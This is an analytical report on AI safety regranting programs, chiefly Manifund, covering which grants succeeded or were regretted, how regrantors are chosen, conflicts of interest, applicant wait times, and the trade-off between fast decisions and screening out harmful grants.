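In a candid progress report posted on Manifund after about four months, Bloom, who worked with Lin on the new version, could not claim that the research had advanced the field much. It had gone slowly, and other people's progress had made some of it redundant. With the two main funders' permission, Bloom switched to sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and built software that many researchers now use. The grant succeeded because the funders had backed Bloom personally and did not insist on the original plan. Lightspeed provided another six months of funding, so Bloom had other support during the most productive period.

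Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, was already the best funded of these projects. Manifund concedes that this makes the case less exciting, but still estimates a tenfold return. Apollo had already raised $2 million, and that season it got another $882,500 from Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's programs, more than twice what the regrantors gave it.

Gavin Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research, another of Richardson's favorites, did less well than hoped. It got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition, and Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors who funded it, had a lower opinion of the grant than Richardson did. Richardson would still have approved the grant knowing the outcome.

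### The grants Manifund regretted

Richardson also picked out three grants as poor fits for regranting. They totaled $550,000, nearly three times the total for Richardson's three favorites and more than a sixth of everything Manifund's regrantors had given before the 2025 program.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, to pilot a new test of AI abilities. The details were confidential, so other funders could learn almost nothing from the grant. Epoch already had substantial support from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though Aschenbrenner noted that none of it was for this project. Richardson wondered whether Epoch and its other funders had thought the project less valuable than the rest of Epoch's work. Richardson also worried that AI companies could use such tests to train more capable models. OpenAI had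 commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of its problems. Richardson thought faster AI progress would probably be harmful, and would have preferred several smaller, more open grants.

Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication about AI safety, later called AI Frontiers, at the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks ran the center, advised the publication and became its editor-in-chief. Richardson liked the first articles and thought the money was reasonably spent. But donors who admired Hendrycks's own work could give to the center directly. They would choose Hendrycks as a regrantor to find good projects elsewhere.

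Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old and that Manifund should have reviewed the earlier WMDP grant, which was similar but had had more time to produce results. That grant paid consultants to help write more than 3,000 questions that test whether AI models contain knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The benchmark became a standard test for methods of removing such knowledge from a model. Several of its authors, including the first, were affiliated with Hendrycks's center, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). In 2026 Manifund listed WMDP among its greatest successes. Funding work at the regrantor's own organization therefore counted against the AI Frontiers grant but not against the WMDP grant, which had turned out well.

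In February 2025, Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organization that works on managing AI risks. SaferAI had several other funders, and Richardson worried that its inexperienced leaders were expanding too fast to use more money well. Letting its director finally take a salary seemed a better use of the money than hiring junior staff. Gleave stood by the grant. SaferAI was one of very few groups to have gained any influence over AI policy in the European Union, and it could not take money from Open Philanthropy. Its inability to take that money is a strong reason for a regrantor to fund it, and Richardson's case against this grant seems the weakest of the three.

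Chen noticed that these grants were all for $100,000 or more, went to established organizations with plenty of money, and were each made by a single, extremely busy regrantor. Chen stressed that none of this made a grant bad, since an experienced organization can sometimes use extra money better than a new one.

Publishing this criticism was unusual and useful, but it does not show that the grants failed. Richardson, who called the whole review "low-confidence, hot takes," objected mostly to things that anyone could have known when the grants were made. Manifund's list of successes, by contrast, is based on what happened years later. Manifund does not seem to have published a similar list of promising grants that came to nothing, although a program that takes risks on new people must have many of them.

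### Should later funding count?

Later funding is a popular measure of a grant's success because it is easy to find and arrives much sooner than research results. It means that somebody with more information than the original funder was willing to put money into the project. The measure works best for new organizations that need to grow, and badly for a finished paper, a one-off event or a researcher who takes a job.

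Small funders, including regrantors, may avoid projects that they expect Coefficient to support. Under Manifund's post about Timaeus, one commenter wanted small funders to support these projects first, and suggested that projects repay them with part of a large funder's grant, much as Lightcone Commons repays its direct grantors. Chen's team liked the idea and would have gone further by letting large funders repay anyone who had backed an excellent project, without a formal program.

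This would get money to good projects sooner, but it would make later funding almost useless for showing whether regrantors find projects that others miss, because the easiest way to be repaid would be to copy Coefficient's taste.

### How to find out

Manifund already asks applicants what other funding they are seeking, as it asked Timaeus. Someone could use the answers from early regrants to list the applications that were still pending elsewhere, then check which ones succeeded and when. If most succeeded within a few months, the regrants mainly saved time, but if most failed, regrantors were funding work that others had turned down. The main difficulty is that funders may give more or less once they know about a regrant, so it would help if they recorded their opinion of the application beforehand.

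A stronger test would compare proposals that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it, as Parker Whitfill suggested for the Future Fund. Regrantors would have to score every proposal they seriously considered. A year or two later, a researcher could check whether each project near the cutoff was under way, how long it had waited for funding and who had funded it. Experts could judge any finished work without knowing who had received a grant.

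Some suitable groups already exist. In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed 91 projects and the round funded 33, which should leave 58 endorsed projects without funding. Bergal reported that the Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants over 16 months and accepted 50% of the applications that passed a first look, so it seriously considered and rejected about as many applications as it accepted, though many may not have been close calls. The Future Fund's staff thought they would have approved about 80% of the fund's regrants by value without deferring to the regrantor, but nobody has followed up on the projects that its regrantors turned down.

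Even the small grantmaking.ai group could be informative. If 80% of the funded projects and 50% of the unfunded ones were under way a year later, the true difference would probably be between about 11 and 49 percentage points. That range is wide, but it would rule out nearly all of the funded projects having gone ahead anyway. However, reviewers may have funded the projects they liked best, which would make the grants look more effective than they were.

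A lottery would solve that problem. When reviewers can't decide between 20 projects and have money for 10, they could choose the 10 at random. They would lose very little, since they had no strong preference. Some applicants would surely dislike it, but they already depend on luck, such as whether the right regrantor sees their proposal.

Manifund's regrantors have funded 201 projects, too few for any of these methods to show whether regrantors are especially good at finding projects as successful as Timaeus. If 1% of projects become huge successes and good regrantors can raise that to 2%, a reliable comparison would need more than 2,000 projects in each group.

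## How regrantors are chosen

Operators usually have to choose regrantors before seeing them make any grants. The two main programs that have published criteria select for much the same qualities but differ in how candidates come to be considered.

| | Future Fund | Speculation Grants | Manifund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities sought | Ideas the fund would miss, good judgment, varied contacts, drive | No published criteria | Good judgment, contacts, drive |
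| People who already have access to money | Less likely to get a budget | No published policy | Mostly not invited in 2025, welcome in 2026 |
| Ways in | Invitation, application, recommendation | No published route | Invitation, application, a donor's nomination, own money |
| Names | Private | 18 of about 40 public | Public |
| Conflicts of interest | Staff screened each grant | Evaluators' opinions don't count toward their own grants | Closer checks on projects the regrantor advises, generally no paying one's own salary |

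The FTX Future Fund invited some people it knew and posted two forms, one for applying and one for recommending somebody else. It leaned toward people who could not easily get money elsewhere and who might learn from the experience. It also warned that many of the effective altruists it most admired would get no budget. This makes sense, because a well-known person with a good idea can usually get a foundation to listen. Outsiders could not check whether the fund followed these preferences, because it kept its regrantors' names private.

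One commenter on the fund's summer results asked for a list of regrantors' email addresses, sorted by subject. Others replied that applicants would swamp the regrantors or study their blogs to tailor proposals to them. One commenter knew a former grantmaker who had left the job partly because of the flattery, but admitted that keeping the names secret made favoritism easier. Manifund's experience suggests that the social effects of being named are tolerable, at least for regrantors with small budgets. Joel Becker, who had worried about them, found that only a few people treated him differently once he was publicly a regrantor.

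In 2025 Manifund wanted regrantors with a record of "being early and right" and enough time to look for projects. It preferred people whose jobs already brought them leads, which favored managers over researchers. It also wanted regrantors from different cities, research areas and competing AI companies. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers because they could already direct money. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview, who could use a Manifund budget for grants too small or too risky for Longview.

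The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not seem to have published how it picks Speculators. Its *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* describes them as volunteers. The 18 Speculators the fund has named include Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, who designed the program's process and software. By contrast, the fund publicly sought evaluators before the 2026 round, asking for candidates with expertise in subjects including climate change, animal welfare and freedom of speech.

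According to Manifund, 15 people applied for budgets in the first week after its 2023 launch. It accepted two, Becker and Renan Araujo, and shortlisted four more. Later that year, Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* reported a waitlist and about one strong new application a week. Giving each of these new applicants $50,000 would have cost $2.6 million a year, more than the program had.

Manifund also offered to list regrantors without giving them a budget, so that members of the public could fund them. This would have let donors choose the regrantors, but few took part. Becker saw only one person, Cullen O'Keefe, add money to regrantors' budgets, and most of it went to Becker.

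### Becker's first budget

Becker later published a frank account of his first months as a regrantor. These must have been in the second half of 2023, since Manifund's program began that July, though the account says 2022. He made eight grants totaling about $51,000, ranging from $1,500 for an explainer on a Chinese cybersecurity agency to $17,550 for ChinaTalk.

Becker had no deep expertise in any one field and thought his advantage was an unusually large professional network. He planned to back people rather than projects. He had once run a prestigious fellowship and believed he had become good at selecting people. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, had taken part in that fellowship and agreed.

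Becker's network turned out to matter very little. Asking his contacts for recommendations led to only one grant, $10,000 for Greg Sadler's organization, and the person who recommended Sadler was a regrantor who had already funded him. Private knowledge led to one more grant, $7,200 for Rob Long's research, but Becker would have known about Long's situation anyway.

Becker wasn't sure why this had happened, but he suspected that leads come from talking to people in person, and 2023 had been one of his most isolated years. The budget may also have been too small to attract good suggestions, since people don't usually bring plans for a new organization to someone with only part of $50,000 left. His contacts also weren't used to looking for projects or thinking of new ones. If the lack of in-person contact was the cause, operators should choose regrantors who meet potential grantees at work,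 as Manifund now tries to do. But choosing different people would not have helped if the budget was the problem.

Becker had more success looking for projects that other funders would probably miss because they were too small, politically awkward or run by unknown people. Three of the eight grantees, including Long, asked for money only because of him. He said, with some hedging, that Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on two others. He also turned down projects he liked when he thought other funders could judge them more easily, and grantmakers with more expertise later funded all of them. He was the first donor to nearly all of the projects he funded, and most later raised significant money elsewhere.

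He estimated that the work would have taken about 59 hours without the extra time he spent on it for fun. Over five months, that is about 12 hours a month, more than twice what Manifund asks for. He took these decisions more seriously than his own donations, mainly because he felt responsible for whether projects happened and did not want to look foolish in front of colleagues.

In the comments, Becker wrote that his returns had started to diminish sharply after about $10,000. Long's grant was by far his best, and he had known from the first day that he wanted to make it. After that, a donor was betting on his taste rather than his private information. He still thought he could have given over $400,000 to projects worth funding in the same five months. But if a regrantor's special advantage runs out after one or two grants, most of a $50,000 budget depends on ordinary grantmaking skill. Becker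 hoped that he had come across unusually little private information in those months.

### Regrantors who don't make grants

More than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had made no grants after about ten weeks. Manifund also started slowly, committing about $70,000 in its first week. Manifund guessed that regrantors were busy, took a long time to write up their grants and were waiting for one another to pay. It organized an evening for them to work on write-ups together, which could help with the writing but not with their lack of time.

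Some of this inactivity comes from how operators choose regrantors. An important job and a good reputation suggest good judgment, but people who have both are also likely to be busy, as Manifund found with most of the well-known people its first donor chose.

Manifund has a reason to choose famous regrantors apart from any grants they might make. In a note to Richardson's review of past grants, Chen wrote that they make fundraising easier and make the program seem more legitimate, though he didn't want to give this too much weight.

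Three of the first ten regrantors announced for 2025 do not appear in Manifund's ledger of grants: O'Gara, Lisa Thiergart and Tamay Besiroglu. Manifund had made an exception for O'Gara, who was a professional grantmaker. Thiergart and Besiroglu were two of its three examples of regrantors from past grantee organizations. The third example, Marius Hobbhahn, made ten grants. The ledger doesn't show whether the three missing regrantors ever took up their budgets, but neither making an exception for a professional grantmaker nor choosing people from past grantee organizations looks like a reliable way to find active regrantors.

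An unused budget does little harm if the operator gives the money to someone else in time. A regrantor who never reads an applicant's proposal can do more harm, because the applicant may be counting on that regrantor.

### A critic and Chen's reply

A reviewer of AI safety funders on LessWrong thought that many of Manifund's best regrantors seemed inactive and that some of the choices of regrantors were "very questionable." The reviewer also wrote that there was a good chance nobody with a budget would evaluate a given application on Manifund, whereas at other funds someone with the power to approve a grant evaluates each one. About two thirds of the open proposals the reviewer looked at had no funding, although this was better than the reviewer had expected.

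Chen agreed that regrantors were less active than he would like and said they made many of their grants in the last months of the year. The reviewer pointed out that applicants couldn't know their chances rose then, and suggested that regrantors write a paragraph about what they wanted to fund so that a language model could send them suitable proposals. This would take little effort to try and would be most useful for regrantors who have good judgment but little time to browse.

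They disagreed more about who should have a budget. The reviewer objected to Leopold Aschenbrenner and especially to Besiroglu, who works at Mechanize. The reviewer considered that company's views on automating the whole economy dangerous. Chen replied that Manifund was less pessimistic about AI than the reviewer, and that people should judge regrantors by their grants rather than their "vibe." He thought Aschenbrenner's one grant was pretty good. Aschenbrenner had in fact funded at least two projects, giving $400,000 to Ethan Perez's research group and $200,000 to Epoch AI. The reviewer was unimpressed by large grants to people who already had plenty of money and wanted to know what had come of the $400,000.

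Chen's standard is fair for someone with a grantmaking record, but Besiroglu had not made any grants. An operator choosing a new regrantor has little to judge by except the person's work and opinions. Someone's opinion about whether faster AI progress is dangerous will probably affect which projects they fund, so it seems reasonable for a donor to ask about it.

Chen invited the reviewer to suggest better candidates. The reviewer named eight people who seemed to understand the hardest parts of AI alignment, were not focused only on their own research and could not already direct much money. One of them, Richard Ngo, was among the ten regrantors Manifund had announced for 2025. None of the other seven is on the list of desired regrantors Manifund published in August 2026.

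### Choosing again with bigger budgets

Operators can improve on their initial choice of regrantors by giving more money to those who do well. In its 2023 application to Open Philanthropy, Manifund argued that these increases would reward good grants and "quantify" a regrantor's track record.

Manifund first raised regrantors' budgets in the summer of 2023, for Marcus Abramovitch and Evan Hubinger. It praised their "excellent regrants" and their work finding and reviewing projects, but hardly any of those projects could have produced results yet, so Manifund was rewarding effort and choices that its staff liked. Speculators' budgets also depend on other people's opinions of their grants, but those opinions come from a panel of evaluators, and a published formula uses them to set the amounts.

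Waiting for results would not solve the problem, because most regrantors make so few grants. In the 2025 program, half of the 14 regrantors in the ledger made five or fewer. Suppose a quarter of regrantors are unusually good, and 30% of their grants succeed, compared with 15% for the others. Each regrantor makes six grants, and the operator increases the budget of anyone with at least two successes. The operator would then give larger budgets to 58% of the good regrantors and 22% of the others. Since there are three times as many of the others, they would make up slightly more than half of the people rewarded. This also assumes that the operator can tell which grants succeeded.

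Another problem is that regrantors may make their best grants first, using what they already know, so a bigger budget would pay for weaker ones. Becker worried about this, writing that limited leads make independent regrantors' early grants "look unusually strong." He still received four budget increases in the 2025 program.

Chen was more optimistic. He thought most regrantors with $50,000 could use between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, and noted that many had written that they would have given more if they could. Becker was somewhat skeptical, because over 30% of Manifund's money had gone to three projects that he didn't think particularly needed regranting: MATS, Apollo Research and the Long-Term Future Fund. Regrantors' wish to give more to projects they have already found doesn't show that they could find many others.

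Increases also do not show whom Manifund should drop. In its August 2026 list, Manifund wrote that it was happy with all of its past regrantors, "possibly excepting Qualy the Lightbulb," who had withdrawn within weeks of the 2023 launch. The list includes Aschenbrenner, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave, who made the three grants that Richardson considered poor fits for the program. It leaves out the three people from 2025 who are not in the ledger, so inactivity may count against someone. But it also leaves out Hobbhahn and Lauren Mangla, who spent their budgets, and Manifund did not say whom it had left out or why.

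### Funding people you know

Manifund's 2023 regrantors included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and several AI safety nonprofits. People in these jobs can judge technical work and often know the researchers personally. Those connections also make them likely to fund friends, colleagues and research like their own.

The 2023 grant to Apollo Research shows both the benefit and the drawback of choosing insiders as regrantors. Tristan Hume, who works at Anthropic, supported it partly because two of Apollo's founders had done work that contributed significantly to Anthropic's interpretability research. Hume had also met both founders and had confidence in them. Few outsiders could have judged Apollo so well. But Hume was also favoring a kind of research that Anthropic already valued, and Apollo later tested Anthropic's models before release. Hubinger, another Anthropic employee, also helped fund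 Apollo.

The money came from Manifund's donors, not Anthropic. A policy like METR's against taking money from AI companies would not necessarily have ruled out this grant, even though Anthropic employees helped choose who would test the company's models. Anyone could learn from the grant page who had made the decision, whereas under the Future Fund's rules only the fund's staff would have known.

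Committee funds have similar problems. The Long Term Future Fund's *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy on conflicts of interest, expected a significant fraction of grants to go to people or organizations its managers already had a relationship with. It therefore proposed that managers disclose conflicts, but that few conflicts should block a grant or require a manager to step aside completely. A committee does have other members who can vote when an applicant is a manager's friend. At Manifund, a regrantor with a conflict can pass the project to another regrantor, as Becker did with a biosecurity proposal in 2023, or may be allowed to fund it after a stricter check by the staff.

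Operators can also have conflicts of interest when they choose regrantors. When Manifund launched its program, an anonymous commenter objected that Rachel Weinberg, who had a $50,000 budget, was Chen's girlfriend. Weinberg was building the website and had no grantmaking experience. In the discussion on Manifund's launch post, Chen replied that they had married the month before. He said that he had consulted the charity's board of advisers before hiring her, and that they both had budgets mainly so they could test the site by using it. The main donor knew about this in advance.

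Weinberg agreed the arrangement looked bad and said nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker. She had been uncomfortable with it from the start. But making grants had helped her find and fix many small problems with the site, and she thought her grants were better than leaving the money in the bank. According to Manifund's newsletter at the time, she later helped fund Timaeus by offering to match 10% of other regrantors' contributions, and Hubinger accepted the offer.

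One commenter suggested that $10,000 would have been enough for testing, and that budgets of this size could be trials for new grantmakers. Chen thought $10,000 would pay for only about one grant. That seems too pessimistic, since he gave Neuronpedia $2,500 that summer and the median grant in the 2025 program was about $6,500. A $10,000 trial would show whether someone found the time to make any grants, though it would not prove that they had good judgment.

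### Whom Manifund wants now

The August 2026 list has 34 possible regrantors. Manifund looks for "taste, dealflow, and hustle," meaning good judgment, a supply of promising projects and the energy to pursue them. It asks for at least one of the three, and preferably more.

| Manifund's category | People |
|---|---|
| Previous regrantors | 8 |
| Others with good track records | 4 |
| Employees of AI companies | 6 |
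| Investors | 2 |
| Founders and successful grantees | 4 |
| Policy and advocacy | 5 |
| People with interesting networks | 1 |
| People with unusual views on AI | 4 |

The categories overlap. At least 15 of the 34 have already been Manifund regrantors, including seven listed under other headings. Manifund says it wants people who have made good choices in the past to have more money to give, and it can more easily judge people whose grants it has already handled.

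Manifund has changed its mind about professional grantmakers and now hopes to invite people from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic, because even they come across projects too small or too strange for their employers to fund. It has still leaned toward people with fewer other ways to make grants. The argument for including professionals is reasonable, but Manifund used much the same one for O'Gara, who has no grants in the 2025 ledger. Manifund also says that being busy should not rule anyone out, especially if their job brings them good leads.

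Six of the 34 work at Anthropic, including Becker, who moved there from METR. One works at Google DeepMind, and none is listed as working at OpenAI, although in 2025 Manifund wanted regrantors from all three companies. If everyone on the list received $50,000, Anthropic employees would direct $300,000 of the $1.7 million, or about 18%. Manifund would like some of them to fund part of their own budgets, which would reduce the cost to other donors but not the influence of Anthropic's staff.

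The regrantors are more varied in their politics. They include Michael Trazzi, who organizes protests against the race to build advanced AI, and Abramovitch, who now works at Mechanize. Manifund doesn't think controversial views should disqualify anyone, since regranting is meant to support projects that people with different opinions believe in. It also wants more regrantors who work on policy and advocacy, because its past grants have leaned toward technical research.

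The founders on the list are Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, Rob Long and Joseph Bloom. Earlier regrantors funded all four, and Manifund likes its network to grow this way. Successful grantees have shown they can start a project, and they probably know others who could. But each joined the network because an existing regrantor liked their work, so they may lead Manifund to people it would have found anyway.

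People have criticized this network as narrow since the program began. In 2023 one commenter noted that Manifund seemed to have no regrantors from Africa or Latin America. A regrantor living in Latin America replied that this had "basically no effect" on which projects to fund, and thought knowing about different opportunities mattered more. Weinberg was disappointed that the program had so few people even from the United Kingdom. Araujo, one of the first applicants to get a budget, had contacts across Southeast Asia, India and South America.

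Three years later, Manifund says it wants people who can connect it to other countries, fields and age groups, but its list has only one name under that heading, Noah Birnbaum. He is a college student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety organization that also employs Weinberg.

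## Speed against accountability

Regrantors can move quickly because nobody else has to agree with them. For the same reason, one person's mistake is enough to fund a bad project. Operators try to limit the damage by screening grants before paying them out, evaluating them later or publishing them. How much oversight a program needs depends on how likely its grants are to do harm and how much a delay of a few months would matter to grantees.

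### How long applicants wait

The times below come mostly from the funders themselves. Many of the current ones are collected in Manifund's bulletin.

| Program | Promised or expected | Actual, where known |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | About 5 working days | 5 days on average |
| Falcon Fund | 1 week | Not published |
| Speculation Grants | From 1 week, with no limit | Not published |
| Manifund regrants | Under 2 weeks after a first conversation | Payment in under a week when necessary |
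| Future Fund regrants | No published target | Staff approval usually within 3 days |
| Future Fund open call | 14 days for most | About 2 weeks for a large majority, longer for 12% |
| Lightspeed venture grants | 14 days | Some seem to have waited over 3 weeks |
| Lightspeed main round | 30 to 60 days | On time or up to 2 weeks late |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 21 days for first feedback | Too new to say |
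| BlueDot Seed Grants | About 4 weeks | Not published |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | Not compared here | Median of 29 days |
| Transformative AI Fund | 6 to 8 weeks | Longer than usual at present |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | 2 months after the deadline | Some had heard within 10 weeks |
| Coefficient Giving, open calls | Up to 3 months | Not published |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | 6 to 8 months in all | Results 5 months after the 2026 deadline |

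These turnaround times start at different points. The Future Fund's three days began after a regrantor had found the project, talked to the grantee and decided to fund it. Manifund's two weeks begin with a conversation that many applicants never get. BlueDot's five days begin when someone submits the form, so they come closest to measuring how long an applicant waits.

Turnaround times for regranting also leave out most unsuccessful applicants. BlueDot has to tell applicants it has rejected them before it can count a decision as made, but a regrantor who isn't interested can leave an application unanswered. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that a Speculator may wait until two weeks after the main round's deadline to see who else has applied. Someone who applies months before the deadline could therefore go all that time without knowing whether they have been rejected.

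Averages can hide long waits, even at funds that answer every applicant. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* gives the fund's mean response time as 54 days, nearly twice the median. The two figures cover different periods, but a few very slow answers probably explain much of the gap. The fund had grown from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023, and could no longer reliably answer urgent applications in time. In 2025 it tried fixed rounds instead. People who applied by February 15 would hear by March 31, which was slower than the old median but easier to plan around.

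In the Future Fund's open call, 12% of applications also took longer. These were more complex, for larger sums, in unfamiliar fields or submitted close to the deadline. In July 2022, more than three months after the call closed, one applicant was still asking whether not hearing back meant rejection.

### Three chances to catch a mistake

| | Before payment | Afterwards | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
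| Future Fund | Staff checked for harm and conflicts of interest | Bonuses for regrantors, and a review that never appeared | Some grants, no regrantors |
| Speculation Grants | The fund can refuse, and Speculators tell one another | Evaluators value each grant and budgets change | Grants in the main round, 18 Speculators |
| Manifund | Staff check legality, mission and conflicts of interest | Staff raise some budgets | Every grant and regrantor |
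| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Staff judge the project itself | Grantee sends a completion report | Running totals |

Only a check before payment can stop a bad grant. The Future Fund relied almost entirely on this check, because outsiders didn't know who its regrantors were and the fund collapsed before its review. But a screen for harm and conflicts of interest doesn't catch grants that are legal, harmless and useless, so the regrantor is the only safeguard against them.

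The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies most on evaluating grants after they are made. This can move future money away from someone with poor judgment, but it can't undo the grant or deter a Speculator who is about to quit. When the fund withdrew a recommendation in October 2026, it could cancel only the unpaid part. Lightcone Infrastructure promised in *Launching Lightspeed Grants* to adjust its venture grantors' budgets in the same way.

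Manifund relies on publication for accountability. Publication mainly helps other funders and donors with their next decision. Proposals are public while they are still raising money, so anyone can also object while funders are still deciding, but funders can ignore the objections. Marcus Abramovitch's complaint about the cost of a TikTok channel did not stop three other regrantors from funding it.

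Publication also leaves out much of the most damaging information. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, a Long-Term Future Fund manager described rejecting people over credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or harm to colleagues. The fund could not publish such reasons fairly, and some of the rejected projects later got money from other funders. In several cases, donors funded projects because they were sure the fund would approve them and thought they could provide the money faster. The fund had already rejected some of these projects.

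A private message to the other funder would have caught this, though it might take a day or two. The same fund manager said other funders often don't think to ask. Asking looks like the easiest extra check for a program that already pays within a week.

Paying in stages also helps. A regrantor who isn't sure about a $50,000 project can send $10,000 this week and look at the work before sending the rest. The grantee can start as soon as they would with full funding, and the regrantor loses only $10,000 if the work is poor and they stop there. Paying in stages doesn't help if the first $10,000 is enough to do harm.

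### The most mistaken optimist

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why a group of well-meaning people can do too many harmful things. Suppose each person can carry out a project alone, and will do so if it seems good on balance. Each estimates the project's true value with some random error. If the project is actually harmful, most will leave it alone, but it will go ahead if even one person overestimates its value enough to think it good. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

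If *N* regrantors independently evaluate a harmful project, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be good, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 40 regrantors and a 5% chance of error for each, the project has about an 87% chance of being funded (1 − 0.95^40).

| Who decides | Chance that the harmful project is funded |
|---|---|
| One person | 5% |
| 5 regrantors who see it | 23% |
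| 40 regrantors who see it | 87% |
| 40 regrantors, then staff who stop 80% of harmful projects | 17% |
| The same, but staff judge it afresh each time someone proposes it | 33% |
| 40 regrantors who always agree | 5% |

A central veto makes a big difference, especially if the staff remember what they have refused. If they reassess the project each time another regrantor proposes it, it gets several chances to be approved. The table also shows why 87% is too high for most real projects. Few regrantors see any given proposal, and a regrantor with a small budget may not be able to fund it alone.

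Real regrantors' mistakes are also correlated, because they read the same things and know the same people. Suppose nine out of ten harmful projects look bad, and each regrantor has a 1% chance of backing any one of them. The tenth looks very appealing, and each regrantor has a 41% chance of backing it. Each regrantor's average chance of backing a harmful project is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 40 funds a given harmful project is about 40%, down from 87% when their mistakes are independent.

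The veto is weaker, however, when staff and regrantors tend to make the same mistakes. If the staff share the regrantors' views, they might catch every harmful project that looks bad but miss every one that looks appealing. About 10% of harmful projects would then get through, because nobody in the program would recognize them as harmful. People who think alike also overlook the same good projects, which defeats much of the purpose of having 40 regrantors.

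Giving many people a veto creates the opposite problem, because any one of them can block a good project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's operating company asked nine outside organizations about disputed grants in 2026, and said that none of the nine could block a grant. If each had held a veto and had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, together they would have blocked 37% of good projects. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a form of the unilateralist's curse in which one person can stop a project alone, rather than start one alone.

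Most of the remedies suggested for the unilateralist's curse would defeat the purpose of regranting. Under a majority vote, 21 of the 40 regrantors would have to make the same mistake, which is very unlikely if they judge independently, but the program would then be a committee. A less disruptive remedy is for each regrantor to imagine being the only one of the 40 who would fund a grant, and ask whether it still seems like a good idea. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead if their estimate of the value is above zero. With two people, each should wait for an estimate about half a standard deviation above zero, and with four, about one standard deviation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse depends on how the agents reason, and that people often wrongly treat it as a flaw in any group of independent agents.

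There is also a case for leaving some of the curse in place. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, because many advances came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom's group suggests that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so a bias toward acting brought them closer to the right amount of action. Similarly, where grantmaking committees turn down anything unusual, a few people who can approve grants alone may correct the balance. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* said the choice was between funding things that shouldn't be funded and missing things that should, and thought it wasn't obvious which error was larger.

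### Where screening is worth the trouble

Most small grants are very unlikely to hurt anyone. Ryan Kidd's $600 grant for a conference poster might be wasted, but it probably couldn't do much damage. Checking such grants closely costs more than it saves.

Suppose regrantors propose 1,000 grants, of which 10 are harmful. Staff who examine all of them stop 8 of the harmful ones but also wrongly block 99 (10%) of the 990 harmless ones. This makes sense only if a harmful grant does more damage than about 12 harmless grants do good. If all the harmful grants are among 50 in risky areas, and staff examine only those 50, they still stop 8 but block only 4 harmless ones.

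The size of a grant is a poor guide to which 50 those are. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia for hunting, which must have cost little, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In AI safety, the risky cases probably include research that could make AI systems more capable, work that reveals dangerous information, and public campaigning by someone likely to alienate people. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down one application because its managers couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more powerful.

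Time spent vetting an applicant can also be wasted. The fund manager who described these rejections once looked into some minor worries about an applicant, then found that a faster funder had already funded the applicant. None of the worries came true.

### When three months are worth more than a better choice

In its launch post, Manifund argued that the world would be better if good projects could start weeks or months earlier. This is surely true if nothing else changes, but a funder that decides faster will probably choose less well.

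Suppose a slow funder takes three months longer than a fast one, and 60% of its grants are good. The others achieve nothing. A good project does a steady amount of good each month until some fixed date, after which its work is no longer useful. Starting three months late costs it those three months. Both funders make the same number of grants of the same size, so the fast funder does more good if:

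share of fast grants that are good > 60% × (1 − 3 ÷ months of useful work)

| How long the work would be useful | Lost to a three-month delay | Share of good grants the fast funder needs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 30% |
| 1 year | 25% | 45% |
| 18 months | 17% | 50% |
| 3 years | 8% | 55% |
| 5 years | 5% | 57% |

If moving quickly lowers the share of good grants from 60% to 50%, it is still the better choice for work that will be useful for less than 18 months, such as a response to a government consultation. Careful selection is better for work that will be useful for longer. That usually includes a new research organization, unless the field is changing so quickly that the organization's first results will soon be out of date.

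Delay can also end a project. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, notes that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. For work that would be useful for three years, the slow funder's 60 good grants in every 100 are worth as much as 55 that start on time. If one in ten of those applicants gave up during the wait, the figure would drop to just under 50, and the fast funder would be slightly ahead.

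Careful selection takes money as well as time. BlueDot's Rapid Grants average about $3,200. Eight hours of investigation at $100 an hour would add a quarter to the cost of each grant, so the investigation would have to improve the choice of grants a great deal to be worth the expense.

One harmful grant can cancel the advantage of speed. For work that is useful for a year, the fast funder's 50 good grants do more good than the slow funder's equivalent of 45. But if the fast funder also makes a harmful grant that the slow funder would have caught, and it undoes the good of more than five others, the slow funder does more good overall. Speed is therefore the better choice when the work is urgent, the grant is small and the worst likely outcome is wasted money.

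In a reply to the post on adverse selection, someone from Manifund argued that a few great successes matter far more than the average grant. In their example, 100 projects include one worth 1,000 points, four that each do 100 points of harm and 95 that do almost nothing. Funding everything gains about 600 points. A careful funder who picked ten projects and avoided all the harmful ones would need a 60% chance of including the great one to do as well on average. The Manifund writer thought that the best projects often don't look very good at the start, so the careful funder might well miss it.

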